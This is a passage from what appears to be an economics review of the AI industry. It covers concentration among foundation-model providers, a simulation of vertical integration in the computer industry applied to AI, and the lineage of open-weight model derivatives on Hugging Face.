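The doubt about Meta was justified. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues report in a November 2026 revision of their paper. But the supply of open models didn't depend on Meta. OpenAI had released open-weight models in August 2025, and by August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, though that figure doesn't measure their use in products. Performance is stronger evidence. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 ranked third on a general index of model ability, according to an evaluation that Xu and colleagues cite.

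The prediction of a concentrated market has held up better. *The Inference Bottleneck* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three major providers to businesses in April 2026. Google owns its chips and data centres, while Anthropic has obtained much of its computing power under contract from suppliers, some of which have also invested in it. Anthropic could raise enough money to enter the market even though computing power was scarce, but the scarcity made it dependent on the cloud companies.

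Newcomers haven't stayed entirely in applications either. Moonshot trains foundation models, and Harvey fine-tuned one of Moonshot's models to make its own legal model. Azoulay and colleagues saw OpenAI's store of third-party plugins as an early sign of an app-store economy, but OpenAI later withdrew the plugins.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts nearly the opposite, that models will become a commodity and value will go to firms with proprietary data, their customers' trust and a working knowledge of those customers' operations. The falling price of a given level of quality fits this view. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model was still rising several-fold a year up to November 2025. If buyers treated models as interchangeable, providers would have little reason to offer such expensive ones.

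### When the general model catches up

A better foundation model improves the products built on it, but may also make them unnecessary. Qian and colleagues write the quality of a fine-tuned model as q = α + V, where α is the quality of the foundation model and V is the improvement from the developer's own data. If α is 60 and V is 20, the developer's product scores 80 and the general model 60. If the provider then raises α to 75 and V stays at 20, the product scores 95 and keeps its 20-point lead.

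But the new model may already have some of the abilities that the old one gained from the developer's data. If these account for 15 of the 20 points that the data added, V falls to 5. The product still scores 80, so its users notice no decline, but its lead over the general model has shrunk from 20 points to 5 and they have much less reason to pay for it. Qian and colleagues' equation excludes this possibility because it treats α and V as independent. In practice, a specialised product's future depends on how much of V the provider can reproduce.

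General models can replace nearly all of what some specialised products offer. A Chinese firm that sold AI-written academic papers lost its revenue once general chatbots could write long texts. Hydari and Muzaffar give a reason to expect more such cases. Customers used to buy a complete accounting or legal product because connecting separate tools was expensive. A general agent can now read files, call tools and pass results between them, so customers have less reason to pay for the parts of a product that the agent can assemble cheaply.

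The company that runs the agent can also build its own version of a popular tool, or change which outside tools the agent tries first. Economists call it envelopment when a platform absorbs another product's functions by drawing on the users they share. Open standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data, make it easier for a developer to serve several agents, but they don't stop the company that runs an agent from favouring its own tools.

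Some founders and investors therefore advise specialised firms to "go headless", that is, to give up their own user interface and sell functions that other companies' agents can call. Hydari and Muzaffar think this suits work that is easy to check, such as extracting figures from invoices, but is dangerous where someone must answer for the result. An agent may draft a reconciliation of accounts, but an audit opinion requires evidence, review and a responsible person's approval. They regard the records and approval process as cospecialised with the AI, because the AI makes the records and process more efficient, and these make the AI's output defensible. A legal product can do both, with citation checks that any agent can call and a controlled process for briefs that go to court.

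Customers have their own reason to keep such a process. If employees write company policy into prompts, someone has to find and correct every prompt when the policy changes, a burden Hydari and Muzaffar call rule debt. A product with a limited set of functions is also easier to specify and test, and it doesn't need a specialised model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count a system as specialised if outside users can ask it to do only a few things, however complex it is inside.

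Liability protects a company like Harvey less than this argument implies, because the lawyer is responsible for the brief, whichever software helped write it. Hydari and Muzaffar acknowledge a similar division in industrial maintenance, where the plant's operator is accountable and the AI firm supplies evidence and recommendations. Such a developer controls the record of past work and the routines built around it, but a customer can move these with some difficulty. LexisNexis is in a stronger position because it supplies Harvey with legal content. Hydari and Muzaffar argue mainly from theory and examples, and don't measure whether firms that kept control of records and approvals retained more customers.

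Responsibility can also shift over time. Lawyers now use software to review documents in large cases, and robo-advisers manage portfolios under the same kind of duty to clients as other registered investment advisers. Hydari and Muzaffar expect more work to move to general agents as outputs become standard, statistical checks become reliable, and regulators and customers accept a new division of responsibility. They suggest that in seven years, a task that now needs a full specialised platform could be a component that any agent can call.

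## How do evolutionary models explain when industries integrate and when they split?

In the double-markup example, the provider works out how the developer will respond and sets its price at 50. Neither firm then has a reason to change, a situation economists call an equilibrium. Comparing the equilibrium for two separate firms with the one for a merged firm can show whether integration pays under given conditions. But the comparison treats each firm's abilities as fixed, so it can't explain why the same industry might integrate in one decade and split up in another.

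Evolutionary economics, which Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), assumes that firms can't work out the best choice and instead follow routines, such as adding 10% to costs to set a price or spending a fixed share of profit on research. Firms look for improvements close to what they already know, so a database company is more likely to improve its database than to invent a chip. Firms whose routines work well earn more and grow, while others shrink or close. Economists call this selection, by analogy with biology. No firm plans the resulting industry, which may never reach a stable state. Economists therefore usually simulate these models instead of solving them, and run each simulation many times because search involves luck.

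### Why IBM made its own chips and then stopped

Computer makers have both integrated and split at different times. In the early 1950s IBM, Burroughs, NCR and others bought vacuum tubes on the open market. After transistors replaced tubes, IBM, RCA and General Electric began making some or all of their own, while smaller firms kept buying theirs. In the 1960s IBM also made its own integrated circuits, which combine many transistors on one chip. IBM turned to outside suppliers after the arrival of the microprocessor, which puts a complete processor on a chip. Its first personal computer (PC), in the early 1980s, used Intel's processor and Microsoft's software.

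Malerba, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Vertical Integration and Dis-integration of Computer Firms*, attribute these reversals to changes in which firms were best at designing and making semiconductors. A computer maker produces its own components when it can match the suppliers, and buys them when a supplier is clearly ahead. The theory that began with Coase instead explains integration by the cost of dealing with suppliers. Malerba and colleagues accept that such costs matter but object that the theory treats technology and firms' abilities as given.

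They tested their explanation with what they call a history-friendly model, a simulation that aims to reproduce the pattern of events in one industry, though not the actual sales or prices. Turning a verbal argument into equations forces the modellers to spell out each step. They can then remove one supposed cause and see whether the pattern changes.

### How the simulation works

The simulation begins with 12 makers of mainframes, the large computers that big organisations used, and 12 makers of transistors. It runs for 250 periods of three months each. Twelve new component makers enter with integrated circuits in period 40, and another 12 enter with microprocessors in period 120. Twelve PC makers enter in period 130.

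Each computer has a quality score, M, which depends on the quality of its components, C, and of the system that the computer maker designs around them, S:

M = [τCʳ + (1 − τ)Sʳ]^(1/r)

The weight on components, τ, is 0.5 for mainframes and 0.75 for PCs. The exponent r has the same values and determines how easily good components can make up for a weak system. If component quality, C, and system quality, S, are both 4, the computer's overall score, M, is 4 for either kind. If C then rises to 25, the starting quality of microprocessors in the simulation, a mainframe's score rises to about 12 and a PC's to about 19. PC makers therefore depend more on the quality of their chips than mainframe makers do.

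Customers favour good computers and popular brands. A firm's chance of making a sale is proportional to M × (1 + s)ᵝ, where M measures how good its computer is and s is its existing market share. The exponent β is 6 for mainframes and 1 for PCs. A mainframe maker with half the market is thus about 11 times as likely to make a sale as a newcomer with an equally good computer, compared with only 1.5 times for a PC maker with the same share.

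Firms in the model build competence through research. They set prices 10% above cost and spend all their profit on research, which buys random attempts at a better design. The average result of an attempt depends 75% on the firm's own last design and 25% on public knowledge, such as published academic research. The firm keeps the best result if it beats the existing design. A leading firm tends to stay ahead because it starts from a better design and can afford more attempts. But each extra attempt helps less than the one before. The best of four attempts is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 16 is only about 1.8 above.

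Every computer maker starts out buying components, under contracts that last eight quarters. Whether it begins making its own depends on this rule:

V = (age of the component technology ÷ 20 quarters, up to a maximum of 1) × (the firm's unit sales ÷ those of the largest component maker)

probability of integrating = V ÷ (1 + V)

Suppose the technology is ten quarters old and the computer maker sells half as many units as the largest component maker. Then V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability is 20%. If the technology is at least 20 quarters old and the computer maker sells four times as many units as the largest component maker, V is 4 and the probability is 80%.

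A firm that already makes its own components uses a different rule. It calculates the proportion, Z, by which the best component on the market beats its own, and returns to buying with probability Z ÷ (1 + Z). The probability is one in three if the outside component is 50% better (Z = 0.5) and two in three if it is three times as good (Z = 2). The rules differ because a firm that makes components can compare them with those on sale, but one that buys them can only guess how good its own would be, using its size and the age of the technology as rough guides. Under both rules, firms decide without working out which choice would earn the most, whereas an equilibrium model would start with that calculation.

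Within one generation of technology, integration is the better arrangement. An integrated firm saves the supplier's 10% markup and spends it on component research. It also gets a bonus worth a tenth of its research budget, because its engineers can design the chip and the system together. Technological breaks can reverse this advantage, because only new, specialised firms introduce a new kind of component. An integrated firm adopts the new technology later, once public knowledge about it exceeds what the firm could expect from its own research on the old one.

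### What the simulation shows

In Malerba and colleagues' model, with results averaged over 100 runs, brand loyalty turns an early lead in mainframes into a near-monopoly during the transistor era. The leader becomes large enough to make its own transistors, which deprives the suppliers of their best customer and keeps them small. The new makers of integrated circuits offer better components, but not by a wide enough margin, and they have few customers outside the computer industry, so the leader stays integrated. Eventually no computer maker buys from the suppliers, and they leave the market.

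Microprocessors are a much bigger improvement. Their makers also sell to the telecommunications, car and consumer electronics industries, so they can grow without the mainframe leader's business. The leader can't keep up, so it starts buying microprocessors. PC makers buy from the beginning because none becomes large enough to make its own chips. Late in the simulation, when microprocessors are mature, the mainframe leader and some PC makers integrate in some runs.

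The modellers then changed one condition at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No customers for components outside the computer industry | The mainframe leader buys microprocessors briefly, then makes its own, and PC makers often do the same |
| Weak loyalty to mainframe brands | No firm dominates mainframes, and few firms integrate |
| No loyalty to component suppliers | The microprocessor market is less concentrated, but computer makers still buy |
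| A smaller improvement from microprocessors | The mainframe leader goes on making its own components, and some PC makers integrate |

The most surprising result concerns loyalty to suppliers. Computer makers did not integrate more when no supplier dominated, because suppliers still grew large by selling to other industries. A buyer can therefore prefer outside suppliers even when those suppliers compete hard with each other.

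These results show only that differences in competence could have produced the history of the computer industry. The modellers chose settings to suit that history. For example, they made the outside market for microprocessors more than 130 times as large as the one for transistors or integrated circuits. They got similar results when they gave 16 other settings random values, but that check left out the four settings central to their argument: loyalty to mainframe brands, loyalty to microprocessor suppliers, the initial quality of microprocessors and the size of the outside market.

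The rival theory may also explain part of IBM's history. According to Malerba and colleagues, IBM worried that suppliers would leak its designs, and some of the largest computer makers feared shortages of key components. Both concerns are about dealing with suppliers, which is not the simulation's focus.

### From chips to foundation models

In AI, the foundation model can be compared to the component and a product such as Harvey's to the computer. Model providers sell to many fields, as microprocessor makers did, so they can grow much larger than any one legal or design software company. Their models are also well ahead of what most developers could train themselves. Under the simulation's rules, a small developer in this position would almost always buy a model rather than train its own. Microsoft is much larger, and its move to run some Copilot features on its own models fits the rule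 that size encourages integration.

The age of the technology is harder to apply to AI because it depends on what counts as a technological break. If each new generation of models counts, the age resets before any firm has reason to integrate. It may be more accurate to treat foundation models as a single break, because a break in the simulation brings in new suppliers, whereas most new AI models come from existing ones. If the count starts with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, the 20 quarters ended in 2025, and the technology's age would no longer be a reason for developers not to make their own models. But the figure of 20 was chosen for semiconductors, and nobody has estimated it for AI.

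Breakthroughs don't always come from new firms either. An established firm can evidently invent a technology and let a newcomer sell it first, as happened when Google's researchers published the transformer and OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, built its business on it.

Firms in the simulation also differ from AI developers in that they can fund research only from their own profit, so a supplier without customers can't improve. Outside investment, such as Microsoft's and Nvidia's in Anthropic, lets a model developer scale up before its sales could fund it. Investors therefore help decide which developers survive, whereas the simulation leaves that decision to customers.

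In the simulation, computer makers also either make all their chips or buy all of them. Real computer makers often made some and bought the rest, or required a supplier to license its design to a second manufacturer. Malerba and colleagues left these arrangements out to keep the analysis simple, but such arrangements are too common in AI to ignore. Harvey, for example, uses a mix of adapted and bought models.

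Developers can download open-weight models, which have no close equivalent among chips. In the simulation, these models most resemble public knowledge. Giving public knowledge more weight made the industry less concentrated and computer makers more inclined to buy, although the effect was weaker than those in the table. But an open-weight model also gives a developer a cheap starting point for its own model, which makes integration easier, so the net effect in AI could be either more integration or less.

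The biggest omission is that component makers never build computers, so they can't compete with their customers or favour their own products. Their markup is also fixed, so they can't raise prices strategically. Foundation-model providers can do all three.

The January version of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) used the term "wrapper trap" for the conditions under which better general models reduce the value of the applications built on them. By December, Zhang and Zhang had rewritten the paper with a third author as a study of how fast models lose revenue, so the trap is best treated as a hypothesis. It is close to the earlier example in which a new model absorbs most of what a developer's data had added.

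### What independent model developers changed

An AI system can also improve directly through use, which the semiconductor model doesn't allow for. *The evolutionary dynamics of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon, 2021) examined this in AI before ChatGPT, using a large survey, 37 interviews with senior executives, and a review of 30 projects at GAMMA, the AI arm of Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

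The industry's work can be divided into three activities. Enablement supplies the chips, storage and data management. Production provides the platforms and software libraries, such as Google's TensorFlow, that programmers use to build AI. Consumption is the use of the finished AI, for example in a call centre or a fraud department.

Consumption of AI can feed back into its production. A bank that uses a model to spot fraud learns which warnings were right and can use this to correct the model. Jacobides and colleagues regard this feedback as unique among general-purpose technologies. Running a steam engine leads to a better engine only through what its operators and designers learn.

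This feedback helped companies that already had many users. The study found that large integrated technology firms, especially Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, controlled most of enablement and production. Better AI improved their existing products, such as Amazon's recommendations and Google's search, and increased demand for their clouds. BCG put AI-related demand for cloud servers and platforms at $5.7 billion in 2020 and expected it to grow by 43% a year, to almost $17 billion in 2023.

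Some of these firms gave their tools away to strengthen the loop. Google let academics use TensorFlow for free and expected them to share their results and help improve it, while companies could pay for an enhanced version. Chinese firms more often sold their tools by subscription, because many smaller businesses there wanted ready-to-use tools.

BCG's involvement gave the researchers access to people who rarely discuss such projects in public. It probably also biased the evidence towards large companies that hire consultants. The study is a good guide to how those companies obtained AI in 2020, but a weaker guide to what start-ups were about to do.

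At that time, a company that wanted its own AI typically trained a narrow model with someone else's tools. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell access to general models that are already trained. In the semiconductor model's terms, the two companies are the competent outside suppliers a specialised firm needs before it can stop making its own components. They had no search engine or online shop to improve with AI, so they had more reason than Google or Amazon to sell the model itself. A company like Harvey could then start with lawyers and software engineers and leave the training to others.

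The integrated firms still have a strong position because the independents rely on large technology companies for computing and investment. The independents can choose what to train and sell, but they have much less freedom in how they obtain data centres.

Independent providers have also weakened the feedback loop between the use and production of models. Because they don't train on business customers' data by default, much of what happens when a law firm uses a model never informs the development of later ones. This gives a provider that wants to learn from use a reason to run its own products, which may help explain why the independents moved into applications.

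### Does scaling lead to concentration by itself?

In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) sees the independents as members of a small leading group, not as a sign that the market has opened up. He argues that the technology itself produces concentration, so explaining it does not require lax regulation or the luck of being first.

He argues that since the 2010s firms have searched for better models mainly by scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models. These work best when they grow together, so a firm that can afford only one of them gains little. Each generation of models also builds on earlier data, software and experience, which makes it harder for latecomers to catch up. Firms with enough capital can then expand into neighbouring layers of the industry. Google, for instance, can design its chips and models to suit each other. Integration secures the leaders'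 position and brings in more money for scaling.

Moggi contrasts this with AI from the 1950s to the 1980s, when researchers wrote rules by hand. Their main problem was turning human knowledge into rules, which more computing did little to solve, and the field remained fragmented and largely academic. He expects today's AI industry to have a concentrated core of models and infrastructure, surrounded by many competing application firms. These firms would still depend on the core, because providers set prices, limit how many requests a customer can send, and decide when models change.

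Moggi's argument starts from the claim that scaling brings strong increasing returns, but the scaling laws he cites describe diminishing ones. Each tenfold increase in computing reduces a model's prediction error by a roughly similar proportion, so each further reduction takes about ten times as much computing as the last. Scaling leads to concentration only if customers pay enough extra for a slightly better model, or if the leader can spread its training costs over far more customers than its rivals can. Both are plausible, but Moggi argues in words and doesn't estimate either effect.

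The leader can change even in a concentrated market. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models, a leading model version typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). This turnover is consistent with Moggi's account, which requires the same few firms to stay near the front but allows the leading model to change.

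*Data Production and the coevolving AI trajectories* (Borsato and Lorentz, 2022) produces several market structures from one technology. It uses an agent-based model, a simulation in which separate firms follow their own rules and interact. Fifty initially identical firms build AI systems and use them to produce data for sale. Some customers want generic data in bulk and care mainly about price, while others want specialised data and also care about quality. Firms can also sell the previous version of their AI technology, but they keep the latest for themselves.

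Selection in the data markets follows a simple rule:

change in market share = 0.1 × (firm's fitness − average fitness) ÷ average fitness × current market share

In both the generic and specialised markets, a firm's fitness rises as its price falls and as it becomes better able to meet demand. In the specialised market, fitness also rises with quality. A firm with 20% of a market and fitness 10% above average gains 0.1 × 0.1 × 20, or 0.2 percentage points, in one period. It can spend the extra profit on research and hiring, and because research succeeds at random, firms that started out identical become different over time.

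After 5,000 periods, a few firms shared the market for generic data and one firm had nearly all the market for specialised data. In the market for AI technology, one firm after another held a temporary monopoly. This turnover was visible only in individual runs, because the average over 50 runs looked like a steady move towards monopoly.

Borsato and Lorentz then varied how often innovations occurred and how large they were. This changed productivity a great deal, but the three markets mostly kept their different structures. Other conditions affected market structure more. When customers cared less about quality, the permanent monopoly in specialised data gave way to changing leaders or to two firms sharing the market. When spending on training produced fewer scientists, even the best firm couldn't hire enough people to serve everyone, and the concentration index for specialised data fell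 from about 93% to 32% (100% means one firm has the whole market).

A shortage of chips could have a similar effect on foundation models. If the leading provider can't get enough computing power to serve all its customers, some of them have to go elsewhere, however good its model is.

This doesn't refute Moggi, because Borsato and Lorentz leave out the cost of AI equipment, which is central to his argument. They also wrote before ChatGPT, and no firm in their model rents out a general AI model for others to build on. If a period is a quarter of a year, as they suggest when explaining one of their growth rates, the market for generic data takes about 500 years to settle, so the early turbulence may be more relevant to AI than the final state.

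### What would count against each account

These studies had different aims, and Jacobides and colleagues mainly described the industry as it was. But each study implies something that observers could check.

| Account | What it implies for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Malerba and colleagues | Developers buy models while suppliers are well ahead and sell to many fields. The largest developers make their own as the technology matures. | Many small developers train foundation models from scratch although better ones are for sale, or large developers keep buying long after they could match their suppliers. |
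| Jacobides and colleagues | Firms that combine clouds, AI tools and widely used products keep their advantage. | Independent developers lead for years without a cloud company's backing or data from their own users. |
| Moggi | A few firms control the leading models for as long as scaling works. | Newcomers with far less computing repeatedly match the leaders while scaling still works. |
| Borsato and Lorentz | Markets with similar technology develop different structures, depending on what buyers want and which inputs are scarce. | Such markets become equally concentrated whatever buyers want and however scarce the inputs are. |

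The semiconductor model is the hardest to refute, because it can produce either integration or specialisation with different settings. An economist could test it fairly by first measuring those settings (how far suppliers are ahead in each field and how much they sell elsewhere) and then predicting which developers will make their own models. Harvey's Tenet wouldn't be decisive evidence, because it is an adaptation of another company's model.

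The evidence against the other accounts is also incomplete. Anthropic's and OpenAI's success with business customers doesn't fit well with Jacobides and colleagues' picture of integrated dominance, but both had the backing of large technology companies. Moonshot's high ranking for model ability fits poorly with Moggi's account, but a ranking doesn't measure revenue or how much computing Moonshot used. A stronger test would follow several newcomers over several generations of models and compare their computing budgets with the leaders'.

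Continued fast progress would help distinguish Moggi's account from the semiconductor model, but a slowdown would not. If scaling stopped working, more firms would make models under either account, because Moggi would expect smaller model developers to catch up, and Malerba and colleagues' rules would lead large application firms to make their own. If progress stayed fast, Moggi would expect leading model firms to extend into applications, whereas suppliers in the semiconductor model stay out of their customers' markets. The share of application revenue that goes to model providers' own products would be a better measure of this difference than the number of application firms, because Moggi also expects many smaller ones to survive.

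## How do specialised models descend from open base models?

Developers rarely disclose how they build their products, but open-weight models are a partial exception, because many developers publish their adapted versions and name the model they started from. The largest public collection is on Hugging Face's website, the Hub. It held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), and 441,895 of them were labelled for text generation.

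### How the Hub records parentage

A model on the Hub can have a model card, a text file that describes it. The card begins with metadata, which are labels for the model's licence, languages, task and so on. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that a developer who has adapted an existing model can enter that model's name as the "base model". Researchers can then link each model to its parent and draw a family tree with the original base model at the root.

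The Hub distinguishes four kinds of descent.

| Kind | How a developer makes the new model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the parent further and saves a full new set of weights |
| Adapter | Leaves the parent's weights as they are and trains a small add-on |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them |
| Quantization | Stores the parent's weights less precisely, so that the model needs less memory |

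An adapter is much smaller than the model it modifies. Suppose one part of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million in total. LoRA, a popular adapter method, multiplies two narrow grids together and adds the result to this one. If the narrow grids measure 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, the developer trains only about 65,500 weights, or 0.4% as many.

Merging needs no training. If a weight is 0.4 in one model and 0.6 in another, an equal merge sets it to 0.5. Quantization, a form of compression, can shrink a model with seven billion weights from about 15 gigabytes to between four and five, small enough for many laptops.

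Developers adapt vision and language models differently. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. Developers had quantized fewer than 0.15% of the vision models, probably because most were still small enough to run without it.

The records have large gaps because naming a parent is optional, and nobody verifies the answer. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models named one. Some developers also name a distant ancestor instead of the direct parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) estimated, from a manual check of 500 model cards, that fewer than half of the cards with useful information on ancestry named the direct parent. The recorded trees are therefore probably flatter than the real ones.

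Researchers can fill some gaps by comparing models' weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples weights at the same positions in two models and measures how similar they are. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on published models, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates.

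Such comparisons matter when a company disputes its model's ancestry. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on one statistic of their weights. The correlation was 0.927, while unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Comparing weights can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers without copying its weights.

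### What models inherit from their parents

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected about 1.25 million model cards and the metadata of 1.86 million models, almost all of those on the Hub at the time. They treated each model's metadata as its DNA and measured how much of it related models share.

Their main measure turns each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term, with rare terms counting for more than common ones. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is:

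similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The similarity is 1 if two models have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. If each model has four equally weighted terms and they share three, the similarity is 3 ÷ (2 × 2), or 0.75. Laufer and colleagues applied this measure only to fine-tuned models. They excluded merges so that each model had one parent, and adapters and quantized models because these rarely have descendants. This left 191,072 links between parent and child but almost 120 million pairs of siblings, so they compared random samples. Five other measures, including some based on the text of the model cards, gave broadly similar results.

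Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random. Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If each child independently changed 20% of its parent's labels, it would match its parent on 80% of them, but two siblings would match each other on only about 64% (0.8 × 0.8), plus the few that both happened to change in the same way. Siblings can be closer to each other only if their developers tend to make the same changes. For instance, if a parent lists ten languages and both of its children list only English, the children's language labels match each other but not the parent's.

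Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation is fast and directional. Some of that direction probably comes from fine-tuning tools, many of which write labels automatically when a developer uploads a model. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Two sibling models may therefore look alike because their developers used the same tool, even if the models do different things.

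Most model family trees are wide and shallow. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned models. Only two of the fine-tuned models had children of their own. Across the Hub, about a fifth of the fine-tuned models with a recorded parent also had a recorded grandparent, but a few lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations.

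The licence changed in 15% of the 320,065 links where Laufer and colleagues could compare it. They put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the direction of these changes. In that order, 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one, compared with about half if changes were random. Commercial licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, were mostly near the beginning. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, and copyleft licences, which require derivatives to keep the same terms, were towards the end.

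Gemma's licence restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. Developers nevertheless often label Gemma derivatives with the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. This creates a legal risk for downstream developers, who may trust the new label and unknowingly break Gemma's restrictions. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement, but carelessness would explain the pattern equally well.

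Child models tended to list fewer languages than their parents, and the language labels shifted strongly towards English. There was no similar shift towards Chinese, despite the growing number of Chinese base models. Uploaders declare these labels themselves, so a model labelled as English after fine-tuning on English contracts may still answer in French. A parent's model card was also about twice as long as its child's on average, so a developer who builds on a late descendant often has less information about it than about the original.

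### How the ability to handle images spread

Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same collection of models, with 3.02 million recorded links, to trace the origins of vision-language models, which work with images as well as text. These models were rare in the main open language families until late 2024 and then spread quickly. Cebrian asked whether developers had gradually converted text models or had started from models that could already handle images.

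Conversions were extremely rare.

| Link from a text-generation parent | Links | Children labelled as vision-language | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22,928 | 50 | 0.218% |
| Merging | 11,594 | 12 | 0.104% |
| Quantization | 10,487 | 14 | 0.133% |

Even these figures may be too high. Quantization can't give a model the ability to process images, so the 14 cases in the last row are probably labelling errors. Errors at the same rate would account for more than half of the apparent conversions by fine-tuning.

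By contrast, 94.5% of the vision-language models that developers made by fine-tuning had a vision-language parent, even though there were 15 times as many fine-tuning links from text parents as from vision-language parents. Donut, a document-reading model from the South Korean company Naver, was the parent in 28% of the fine-tuning links between vision-language models, and the top three parents accounted for 49%. Biologists call this kind of concentration a founder effect, where a few individuals start a new population and pass on their traits to most of it.

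About 60% of vision-language models had no recorded parent. Cebrian treats these as new founders but warns that missing records inflate the number. Many of them contain a text model. LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, the second most prolific founder, connects an image-processing component to the language model Mistral 7B. Text models therefore contributed more to the spread of image handling than the recorded links suggest. But building and training the connection takes much more work than ordinary fine-tuning. A downstream developer can easily specialise an ability the base model already has, but usually has to wait for a model maker to add a new kind of input. After a family's first text model, the wait ranged from about a month for Google's Gemma to about 26 months for the Chinese GLM family.

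### Counting the descendants

Alibaba's Qwen has the most published descendants of any model family. Hugging Face's August 2026 report on open models, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on the Hub. That was 4.7 times the number for Llama and 2.6 times that for all of Meta's models. Google's models had 82,506. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so at least a quarter of the total was less than eight months old.

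Alibaba gives a much higher figure of more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out the discrepancy and notes that Alibaba also runs its own model-sharing platform, ModelScope. Models published there may explain some of the difference, but Hugging Face's count is safer to use because it covers a single public platform.

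A stricter method also puts Qwen first. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes copies merely converted to run on people's own computers and models with five or fewer downloads. Among new derivatives of the leading open language models, Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

Many derivatives have hardly any users, and a count of derivatives is not a count of customers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) draws on Hugging Face's internal download records. Of 1.88 million models, it keeps the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The other million or so accounted for the remaining 2.4%.

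Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Testing software repeatedly downloads OPT-125M, an old Meta model that few people use, while a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's models processed more tokens than any other open model maker's in January 2026, although Qwen's had far more new derivatives.

Longpre and colleagues also found intermediaries that the four-layer picture of the industry leaves out. They quantise or repackage other people's models to run on ordinary computers. Three of them accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models published in the year to August 2025. They resemble distributors more than downstream developers, because they adapt models to hardware rather than to particular kinds of work.

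The Hub's records also leave out most of the commercial industry. Harvey's queries to Claude create no link on the Hub, and neither does an open model that a company fine-tunes and keeps private. Longpre and colleagues cite research that attributes 80% of model use and 95% of revenue to closed models.

### How far the biological analogy goes

Evolution by natural selection requires heredity, variation, and selection, where selection means that individuals with some inherited traits leave more descendants than others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) assumes all three in order to derive how competition between lines of models could shape what they learn. The Hub provides good evidence of heredity and variation but much less of selection.

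A fine-tuned model begins with an exact copy of its parent's weights and usually stays close to them, which is why Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can identify the parent. The "DNA" that Laufer and colleagues studied consists of labels, and a developer can change a licence label without changing the weights. Their findings are therefore better evidence of how developers describe their models than of how the models' abilities evolve.

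Variation comes from new training data and from merging models. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction, though the comparison is loose because a developer can merge five models at once or combine a model with its own grandparent.

To show selection, researchers would have to find that models with a certain trait have more descendants. Laufer and colleagues infer "environmental pressures" from the direction in which labels change, but a label changes when a developer makes the child model, before anyone has decided whether to build on it. A better test would count the descendants of models that are similar in quality but have different licences. Horwitz and colleagues come closer to this with their finding that merged language models had 30% more influence, measured by downloads of their descendants, than unmerged siblings. They caution that merging may not be the cause.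 Developers may, for instance, choose to merge models that are already popular.

The clearest flaw in the biological analogy is that developers design models deliberately. Mutations arise whether or not they will be useful, while a developer chooses training data to get a particular result. A developer can also use distillation to copy an ability from an unrelated model family, or abandon its old weights and train a new base model from scratch.

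The family trees don't link two models from the same company if neither descends from the other, so Laufer and colleagues count two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as separate families. The two share Alibaba's engineers, data and methods, which are close to what Nelson and Winter call a firm's routines. To explain why one base model is better than the last, an economist would therefore have to study the firm that trained it.

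Owners and governments can also stop the release of new open models, even when many specialised models are based on earlier ones. Meta kept Muse Spark closed even though developers had published tens of thousands of models based on Meta's earlier ones. In August 2026 The Next Web reported that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Under such limits, developers abroad could keep adapting the Qwen models they had already downloaded but might not get newer ones.

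## Does leadership among model providers last?

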